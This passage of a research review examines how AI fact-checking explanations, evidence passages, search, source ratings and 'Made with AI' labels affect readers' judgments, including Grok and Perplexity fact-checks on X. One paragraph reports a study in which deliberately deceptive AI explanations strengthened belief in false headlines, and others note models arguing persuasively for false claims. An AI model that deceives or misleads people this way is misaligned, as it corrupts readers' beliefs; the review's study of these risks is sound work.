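These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be before its explanations help readers more than passages do. Let *a* be the share of claims that the AI gets right. The average scores are then:

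with explanations: 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.35 + 0.52*a*

with passages: 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*) = 0.54 + 0.25*a*

The two are equal when 0.27*a* = 0.19, which gives *a* = 0.70. Readers therefore do better with the explanations when the AI is more than about 70% accurate, and with the passages when it is less accurate than that. GPT-3.5's accuracy was only a little above 70%, which is why the two groups scored about the same.

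If the AI were right 95% of the time, readers would judge about 84% of claims correctly with its explanations and 78% with passages. Of the five claims in every 100 that the AI got wrong, readers would misjudge about three with explanations and about two with passages. The average improves because the AI makes fewer errors, not because readers get better at catching them.

The calculation assumes that readers would treat a better AI exactly as they treated GPT-3.5, which is unlikely. Amaddio and colleagues found that people believed a correction more when they thought the checker was more accurate. A better model's mistakes may also be harder to see. When people in Si and colleagues' experiment rejected a wrong explanation, 41% of the time they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was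 false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves much less often.

Suppose instead that readers accept 98% of the better AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Their average score rises to about 94%, but they now catch only one in ten of the AI's errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the errors are about, since one mistake about a medicine may matter more than ten harmless ones about baseball.

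The 70% figure is also imprecise. Each person saw only four or five claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so the 35% score comes from roughly 70 judgments. If the true score were 25%, explanations would need an AI that was right 78% of the time. If it were 45%, the AI would need to be right only 53% of the time.

The estimate can still help in choosing between designs. The best model in He and colleagues' test was right about 64% of claims that were new to it. That test had three possible answers instead of two, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that showing passages may be safer for a new rumour and showing explanations may be safer for a long-settled fact. However, there may not yet be any good passages about a new rumour.

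### A similar result in a different task

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people to check an AI's answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. In one, they changed the location of a study of Scottish grouse to Alberta, Canada. Some participants checked the answers against the full article, some against the three most relevant paragraphs, and others against an explanation that an LLM had written.

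| What people had | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 83% |
| LLM explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 81% |

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have chosen the explanations for their speed. The two acceptance columns are calculated from the published averages. If people accept a share *c* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, then:

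acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3. People with LLM explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers and judged 80.8% correctly, a difference of 5.7 points, so *w* is about 60%, close to the 65% of wrong explanations that people followed in Si and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy above which explanations help more than passages is also similar, at about 74%. To help more than the full article, explanations need to be about 82% accurate.

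The experiment's design put explanations at some disadvantage, though. The prompt told the LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though some explanations disputed those anyway. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they thought they were getting an independent check when they mostly got arguments for the answer they were shown. A platform can avoid this by having a second model look for faults, as X's AI note writer does. But any system that reaches a verdict before writing the justification has the same weakness to some degree.

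People given the explanations also trusted the AI that supplied the answers more. They rated it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the article and 4.3 for those given the paragraphs. Yet they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. So asking readers whether they trust an explanation may not reveal how much it influences them.

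### Arguments for both sides

One possible remedy is to have the AI argue both sides without giving a verdict, much as evaluative AI does. When Si and colleagues tried this, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. On these figures, a single explanation gives better results on average whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time.

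When an LLM argues both sides of a claim, it can argue convincingly for the false one. GPT-3.5 argued for and against the false claim that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins. Its argument against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, but its argument in favour cited Wikipedia for the wrong one, and some readers believed it. Readers mostly chose whichever argument seemed more convincing, which helps only if the truth is easier to argue for.

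GPT-3.5 was asked to argue for both sides, but sometimes it couldn't make a case for the wrong one or didn't follow the instruction to try. In about 27% of cases, people noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, and adopted it. This clue was helpful, but it came from a weakness in the model, and readers would lose it with a model that can write a good case for anything.

*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone did. The explanations were deliberately deceptive, so they are closer to propaganda than to honest mistakes, but a reader who sees only the text may not be able to tell the difference.

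### Evidence and doubt beside the verdict

Platforms could also show passages of evidence next to the AI's explanation, so that readers can catch its mistakes. Si and colleagues gave one group both. Of the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, that group judged 43% correctly, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation and 54% for people who saw only the passages. The group with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation saved them no time.

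Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to passages brings no benefit. But each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their figures imply an overall score of about 77% with both passages and explanations, compared with about 73% with passages alone.

Warren and colleagues, whose screen put two documents beside the AI's verdict, are more optimistic. The AI was wrong about four of the eight claims. People used its prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how often they used wrong predictions:

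- 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty
- 39.5% with an ordinary explanation of the verdict
- 35.5% with no explanation

The 35.7% and the much higher 65% in Si and colleagues' experiment measure different things. Warren and colleagues' participants chose between using the prediction and doing more research, so they could avoid a mistake without knowing the answer. They also saw an AI that was wrong half the time, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

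The two papers still differ on whether an explanation does harm when readers also have the evidence, which may be because their experiments compared different things. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a verdict, with or without an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the people who received only passages saw no verdict. Both results would make sense if the verdict is mostly what misleads readers and the explanation adds little once they have the documents. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the two groups that saw a verdict had the two lowest scores on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither had a group that saw only a verdict.

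Warren and colleagues can't tell how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Their study does show that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% clicked. Warren's participants may have read more partly because they had done a practice round and had time to read. Explanations reduced reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who got an ordinary explanation and 55% of those who got an explanation of uncertainty.

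Explaining the AI's uncertainty was meant to make people more careful. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated this false, with 31% certainty. The explanation listed one phrase in the documents that contradicted the claim and two that seemed to agree with it. Some participants used such lists to decide when to trust the system less, while others found them confusing.

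The percentage itself had a clearer effect. People used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. But the researchers had chosen claims for which the AI's certainty was unrelated to its accuracy, so the percentage could not help people decide when to trust the AI. Before showing a certainty score, a platform should check that the score predicts mistakes on its own posts.

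### Questions instead of answers

An AI could also turn its explanation into a question, so that the reader has to find the flaw. Suppose somebody writes that crime rose after a new mayor took office, so the mayor caused it. The AI would ordinarily explain that the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else may have caused the rise. It could instead ask, "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that the mayor caused it?"

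In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge the logic of socially divisive statements. People recognised flawed statements better when AI asked them questions than when it gave ordinary explanations or no feedback. The questions also made them keener to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

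These results are encouraging, but the AI in the experiment was always right, so they don't show whether questions protect readers when the AI is wrong. A question can mislead too. If an AI asks whether the shadows in a genuine photograph look odd, the reader may start to see odd shadows. Readers can also find a flaw in logic just by thinking, but they can't work out when a photograph was taken that way.

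Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, says that such questions could reduce over-reliance. It also warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users. That advice makes sense for all the remedies here, because nearly all the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to concentrate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

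Readers might resist a wrong AI better if they made up their own minds first. In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) considered testing people before and after they saw an AI's prediction, but decided against it because they expected people to stick to their first answer, which would have hidden the AI's influence. Their expectation suggests that deciding first might help, but they didn't test it.

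The researchers tested an AI that had no information its user lacked. Each participant rated 26 tweets about COVID-19 as accurate or inaccurate, and an AI learned from those ratings to predict how the same person would rate others. Participants then rated 26 more tweets with the AI's predictions hidden, and a final 26 with them visible. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained a separate copy of the AI for each of these two stages. Among the 50 people whose AI worked properly, ratings matched the hidden predictions 65.6% of the time and the visible ones 74.7%.

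People therefore moved towards a prediction of their own opinion, even though it gave them no new information about the tweet. The effect grew as they went on. The visible predictions always came last, so tiredness may have made people more willing to agree, but a nine-point gap is large for such uninformative predictions.

The AI's influence disappeared when people wrote down their reasons for a rating. Asking for reasons may help because it makes people think of some. But participants had to give reasons for only three tweets in each stage, though they could explain more. They may have picked tweets they already had firm views about, and firm views are harder to sway even without written reasons.

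In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had formed a view before seeing the AI's mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. Judging first therefore makes people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to correct their own with its help.

### A month of using AI

Making a judgment first doesn't always stop people from following AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed each one with a chatbot. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and it could respond to their reasons, which a label or a single piece of advice cannot do. Since it argued only for correct answers, the experiment doesn't show whether it could have talked people into wrong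 ones just as easily.

Rani and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people learn anything from such help from AI. They followed 67 people for a month, with three-part sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each item paired a headline with a picture, and the fakes were AI-generated.

1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
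3. They judged new items without help.

Discussing an item raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But scores on new items immediately afterwards fell from session to session, and by week 4 they were 15.3 points lower than in week 0. Nearly all of the fall came from people mistaking fakes for real items.

This could mean people lost the habit of checking for themselves. The share of their messages expressing agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, which fits that interpretation. In the final week, one participant said they had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories.

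The scores from the start of each session make a lasting loss of skill less likely. Before using the chatbot in week 4, people were 6.8 points less accurate than before using it in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done clearly worse at the start of the session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger fall. The better-supported conclusion is that a month of help did not measurably improve people's skill.

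Even the 15.3-point fall rests on little data. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Those who remained judged only four new items at the end of each session, so the fall amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person. The items may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers began with 55, removed six that the AI had misjudged, and spread the other 49 across the study. If week 4 happened to include harder fakes, scores would have dropped even if nobody had become less skilled.

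The most serious gap, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is that no group did the same tasks without AI. Such a group might also have done worse by week 4, through boredom or because the novelty had worn off, so nobody can say how much of the fall the chatbot caused.

Removing the AI's six mistakes means the study can't show whether growing trust would have led participants to accept more errors. They spent a month with an AI that was meant to be right every time, and they reasonably learned to agree with it. A real chatbot would sometimes have been wrong, and people who noticed might have stayed more alert.

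The paper's account of individual participants is less convincing than its measurements. It sorts people into five types by how their attitudes changed, but uses nearly the same quote from one person to illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".

Chatbots might teach better by asking guiding questions. In Rani and colleagues' study, such questions were correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fakes during the discussion (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new fakes afterwards (+0.29). The later benefit fits Danry and colleagues' case for questions, but the lower accuracy during the discussion doesn't, perhaps because Danry's participants needed only logic, while Rani's needed facts. Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies at several stages, so a few correlations of this size could arise by chance.

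AI help can improve people's own decision-making skills. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that guesses a person's answer and explains how its own reasoning differs. Compared with ordinary explanations, this improved those skills without making people's decisions less accurate. On a disputed post, such an AI might write, "You may think the changing totals show tampering, but totals always change while officials count." It would have to guess the reader's mistake correctly, which is easier in a set exercise than with millions of readers who doubt the same post for different reasons.

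## Whether help without a verdict improves judgment

An aid that states no verdict can't mislead readers with a wrong one, but it helps only if they notice it and draw better conclusions from it. The Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment did help readers draw better conclusions, but software had already found the passages, and the researchers had recruited people to read them. Most people on social media aren't trying to judge anything, and the help they get is more likely to be a rating of the source, advice to look something up or a label about how a picture was made.

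### Source ratings

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and whether it repeatedly publishes false content. The company's browser extension puts a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green if the site scores at least 60 and red if it scores less. Readers can click the shield for an explanation.

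In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension on people's own computers. In May and June 2020 they offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install it, and 80% of that group still had it running in the last week. Three to four weeks later, 3,337 people answered a second survey, and 968 participants also shared records of their browsing.

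The ratings had no measurable effect on what people read. The estimated changes were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call anything below 0.2 negligible. The survey also asked about ten widely shared statements on COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. People with the extension believed both the true and the false statements as much as everyone else did, and their trust in the media didn't change.

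One reason is that most participants had little unreliable news to avoid. More than 65% hadn't visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment. The median participant also spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where many of the shields would have appeared. The researchers couldn't record how many shields anyone saw.

The tenth of participants who read the least reliable news may have benefited. The average reliability of what they read rose by 5.4% while the ratings were working, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging and the free shields lost their colours. Aslett and colleagues think these people may have learned which sites to avoid. That is possible, and they are the readers a platform most needs to reach. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, a tenth of the 968 participants is fewer than 100 people, divided between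 two groups, and the effect grew after the ratings stopped, so it could easily be chance.

The experiment had no group that saw verdicts, so its result can't be compared directly with Martel and Rand's findings on warning labels. Martel and Rand's participants judged the same headlines that carried the labels, while the people with the extension judged statements they might have met anywhere, including on television. In earlier experiments that Aslett and colleagues cite, a rating beside a mock article affected whether people believed it. So a red shield may well help someone who is looking at a dubious article, yet have almost no effect on what the public believes.

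### Searching for oneself

Platforms, charities and governments have all encouraged readers to look up articles they doubt. Aslett also led five American experiments on whether this helps people judge the articles, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Participants judged popular news articles, most only a few days old. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common answer counted as correct.

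In two of the experiments, one group searched and another didn't. In the other three, everyone judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The last two columns show by how many percentage points searching changed the share of judgments that an article was true.

| Experiment | Who searched | Age of the articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of two groups | Up to 2 days | +5.7 | +7.2 |
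| 2 | Everyone, after a first judgment | Up to 2 days | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Everyone, after a first judgment | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4, on COVID-19 | Everyone, after a first judgment | Up to 3 days | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | One of two groups | Up to 3 days | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in all five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The three experiments that had people judge an article before and after searching had no group that judged it twice without searching, so second thoughts may explain some of the change. The first and fifth experiments don't have that problem and gave similar results.

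The paper's title mentions only false articles, but the last column matters just as much. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so discernment improved by 1.5 and 4.3 points. In the other three, discernment fell by 1.9 to 5.0 points. These subtractions ignore sampling error, but they suggest that searching made people more willing to believe articles in general, without consistently helping them tell true from false. Much of the gain on true articles also came from low-quality sources. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles from these sources by 10.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for those from mainstream sources.

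The fifth experiment gives the best clue to the cause, because a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since their search terms partly determined what they saw.

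One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Reliable outlets are unlikely to use that phrase, so a search for it mostly finds pages that repeat the article's claim. When people included "engineered" in their searches, 63% of the searches returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without that word. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or phrase on which search engines have little credible material to offer. Some publishers create data voids deliberately by repeating distinctive phrases and encouraging readers to search for them.

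When people pasted in the article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. But only about 9% of searches were of this kind, so they account for roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. If nobody had pasted in headlines or web addresses, the overall share would have fallen only from about 26% to 21%.

Not every study has found that searching backfires. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 before searching to 1.9 after. They had doubted the videos from the start, so perhaps they searched for reasons to reject them. The study also had no group that rated the videos twice without searching, so something other than searching may have caused the drop.

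Google's results have changed since these experiments and now often begin with an AI summary, so the 38% figure is out of date, but readers probably still tend to treat repetition as confirmation. A platform could reduce the danger by linking to pages it has chosen, much as researchers chose the passages in the laboratory experiments. Aslett and colleagues showed nobody a verdict in any of the five experiments, so we can't learn from them whether a label would have served these readers better than a search.

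### Checking skills and accuracy prompts

Caulfield's SIFT routine teaches lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its source. Someone who doubts the famine article would look up the website that published it instead of the phrase "engineered famine". This should avoid many data voids, because the reader no longer searches with words the article's author chose.

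The search experiments offer a little support for teaching such skills. People who scored one standard deviation higher on digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points less likely to paste in a headline or web address. But this correlation doesn't show that a lesson would change anyone's habits. Better evidence comes from an experiment cited in the NewsGuard paper, in which a digital media literacy lesson helped people in the United States and India distinguish mainstream news from false news. Aslett and colleagues also list that lesson among measures that can reduce belief in accurate information. Both findings can be true if the lesson reduces belief in false news more than it reduces belief in accurate news.

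Lateral reading also helps less when a post is misleading for some reason other than its source, as with the Los Angeles ballot screenshot, which did come from the Associated Press.

An accuracy prompt requires much less effort, but it can only make people use what they already know. That may be enough to stop someone from carelessly sharing an absurd headline, but it doesn't give them the information to judge whether a video shows Tel Aviv.

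The NewsGuard paper reports that real-world experiments support using accuracy prompts to improve what people share. Aslett and colleagues suggest that prompts may have less effect on what people read in private, because reading a falsehood, unlike sharing one, can't damage a person's reputation. If they are right, a platform could use prompts to slow the spread of false posts without expecting them to change many beliefs.

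Clayton and colleagues come closest to comparing a general reminder with a verdict. Their general warning lowered belief in true headlines, while their tags on particular headlines didn't. But a warning is more alarming than a prompt with a neutral question about accuracy, so prompts may not have the same side effect. A platform could test this by showing prompts to one group of users and verdicts to another, then measuring belief in both true and false posts.

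### "Made with AI"

A label on origin shows how a picture, video or text was made, but not whether its content is true. An AI-generated diagram of the heart, for example, can be accurate. Readers still tend to treat "AI-generated" as a warning.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested an "AI-generated" label on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people less likely to believe or share a headline, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Some participants saw the verdict "false" instead, and the AI label had about a third of that verdict's effect. People didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the writing without human supervision. That is often wrong, since many writers use AI for only part of the work.

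Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report; nobody saw a label judging whether it was true. Those who saw the ChatGPT statement rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, and were less interested in learning about the policy. The statement didn't reduce their support for the policy or make them more worried about online misinformation in general. It had a smaller effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people had barely heard of the technology, so the effect may be smaller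 now.

The case for origin labels is stronger when a post offers a picture as proof. If AI generated a photograph of a politician's arrest, the photograph is not evidence that the arrest happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on such posts in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. They compared process labels, which describe how the image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead.

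In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "False" label reduced it by 0.23. That difference could easily be due to chance. But only the "False" label clearly reduced willingness to share the post. Some people evidently share pictures they don't believe, perhaps because they find them funny.

In the second experiment, the researchers combined the two approaches in a label stating both that an AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people. This label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Each part also lowered belief on its own, and the researchers found no sign that either strengthened the other's effect. When asked how useful the labels were, people said even the plain AI label had helped them somewhat to understand whether the content was true, so they had drawn a verdict from a label that stated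 only the image's origin.

The inference was correct for these images because all of them were misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the labels would affect accurate or harmless AI content, which makes up much of what platforms label. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that such content would lose some credibility too. A harm label avoids that loss if a platform puts it only on misleading posts, but then somebody has to decide which posts are misleading, so the platform is again giving verdicts.

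*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI label, a fact-check label and a community note in a survey of 1,018 Dutch people. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that labels do little overall, which seems too pessimistic. On seven-point scales, belief in the false claims and trust in the pictures were each about 0.3 points lower in the three labelled groups combined than in the group without labels. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone would produce gaps that large less than one time in 20. All three labels also told readers that the claim was misleading, so the study compares sources of the same verdict and can't show how a label giving only a picture's origin would perform.

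### A graded indicator instead of a yes or no

If readers misread "Made with AI", a platform could show how much evidence supports a text instead of who wrote it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, designed an indicator for this purpose, which they call provenance density. Software splits a text into separate claims, searches the web for each and gives every source it finds a weight:

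weight = reputation of the source × (share of the claim's keywords found in the source)³

Government sites, universities and major news organisations have a reputation of 1, and sites such as Reddit have 0.1. Cubing the second part penalises loose matches, so a reputable page containing half of the keywords gets a weight of only 0.125. The software adds up the weights for each claim, raises that sum to the power 1.2, and adds the results for all the claims to get the total evidence. The score is then:

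score = consistency × tanh(total evidence ÷ 5)

The tanh function turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. Consistency measures how often an AI's five answers to the same question don't contradict one another.

To test the display, the researchers asked 81 people to each rate three short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel with the new indicator. The table gives the average ratings.

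| What people saw | Fabricated texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence indicator | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The impressive result in the last row shows how well the indicator would work if it never made a mistake. The researchers gave every true text the highest score and every fabricated one the lowest, instead of using the software's real scores, so nobody saw the grades in between. For a true text, the panel read "High / Verified" and showed that five out of five claims had checked out. Most readers would take that as a verdict, so the experiment is better evidence for giving readers correct verdicts than for leaving them to judge.

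In Zhang and colleagues' data, true texts scored higher with the AI banner than without it, so the data don't support their further claim that AI labels impose a "transparency penalty" on accurate text. The study's design may explain the higher scores, because the only true text without a label was about quantum computing, while the true texts with the banner were about matcha and silk. About 27 people rated the quantum text without a label.

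The real scores barely separated true answers from false ones. The researchers ran the software on 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and 41 of those answers were false. Given one true answer and one false one, the score would have ranked the true one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reason is that many web pages support popular misconceptions.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up the evidence for all the claims without dividing by the number of claims. A text with five claims, each with three perfectly matching sources of high reputation, scores about 0.999 if the AI's answers are consistent. Adding five invented claims with no sources doesn't change the score unless they make the answers less consistent. An indicator that showed "5 of 10 claims supported" would be more informative and much harder to manipulate.

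### Origin labels on the platforms

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, with a few months' grace for existing systems. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examines how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube handle such content. The researchers generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them wherever the platform accepted the format. Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. The platforms also removed most of the original marks, which makes a copy harder to identify as AI-generated if someone downloads it and reposts it elsewhere.

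The researchers then searched for posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and examined 400 of them by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass for genuine. The platform had labeled only 14 of these (33%). The sample is small, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes too.

Because so many labels are missing, the absence of one gives readers little information. About 8% of the posts without a label were deepfakes, compared with about 11% of all 400 posts. Readers who assume that an unlabelled picture is real will therefore often be wrong. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which AI labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label.

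Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X presented a trial of automatic labels in November 2026. The labels would explain how AI was used in a post and why the system flagged it. The explanation is partly for authors, who can contest the label, and X hopes to use their objections to train its detector. Hutchinson notes that false positives could annoy authors. False positives could also mislead readers, because a genuine photograph of an attack would look fake if it were labeled as AI.

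Meta will restrict recommendations of realistic AI-generated images, videos and audio on Instagram and Facebook if their creators haven't disclosed the use of AI, as Puri (2026) reports in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*. Creators can appeal if the software is wrong. Because the rule depends on disclosure rather than truth, it could restrict an accurate AI illustration that lacks a label but wouldn't affect a real photograph with a false caption.

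## Who controls the verdict and which readers accept it

When a platform shows AI verdicts, whoever runs the model gains some influence over what the public believes, and readers may accept or reject a verdict because of who runs the model. The best evidence on both points comes from X, where users can ask the same question of two chatbots with different owners, xAI's Grok and Perplexity, which both answer under posts.

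### Who asks which bot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of everything people asked the bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Asking may not be a strong habit, though. In *Asking Grok*, which examined 169,137 prompts, 76.8% of users appeared only once. Some of them probably asked again outside the sample, but many may have just been trying Grok out.

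Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds of raters found the same. The models may have picked up a bias from the fact-checkers, whose articles they find when they search, though a bias against Republicans would be surprising in Grok, which Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI. Because users chose the posts, the result covers only posts that somebody questioned.

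A platform can change which party gets more flags by changing who selects the posts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites research in which people who requested a Community Note disproportionately picked posts by Democrats, while the contributors who wrote notes more often picked posts by Republicans.

### How often the bots agree

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining 33.8%. If every claim in the 13.6% had a definite answer, one bot was wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts both had rated was at least 6.8%, not counting any mistakes they shared.

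Wack and Warren later had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts Grok had answered. The two models agreed on 82% of the posts where both reached a clear verdict. When undecided posts are also excluded from the earlier study, agreement between its bots rises from 52.6% to at most 79% (52.6 ÷ 66.2), so the two results are close.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The bots' shortfall was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because chance alone could move each figure by roughly ten points in a sample this small. In a September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, the sample grew to 188 posts and the gap shrank. The model Grok-3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9%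 of the time, and the three hired fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time.

Part of that change may come from which version of Grok the researchers tested. In the earlier study, Grok's verdicts matched fact-checkers' more often through its developer interface than on X, and its score through that interface was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' own. An auditor who tests only the developer version may therefore be evaluating a better checker than the one readers use.

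The fact-checkers' 64.0% agreement is also low. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* describes professionals from different organisations as typically agreeing closely, but those organisations choose claims they expect to settle, whereas X users ask about whatever they see. If fact-checkers disagree on about a third of such posts, a one-word verdict will often hide a real dispute, whichever model writes it.

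### When readers learn the bot's name

Renault, Mosleh and Rand then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading fact-checks by the two bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But participants' reactions split by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

So people were probably divided by what they associated with Grok rather than by AI itself. A platform could well make its labels more persuasive by leaving off the model's name, but readers have good reason to want to know who runs the checker, and the name is their best clue to a possible conflict of interest.

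### Fairer but less able to judge

Some evidence suggests that AI can reduce suspicion between the parties. Chae and Tewksbury told participants either that people had produced a fact-check or that AI had written or retrieved it. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias when they knew AI had been involved. Neither kind of fact-check changed how participants felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought the politicians were. One reason partisans can accept a correction may be that it doesn't require them to abandon their side.

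Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans and showed them invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels from AI reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

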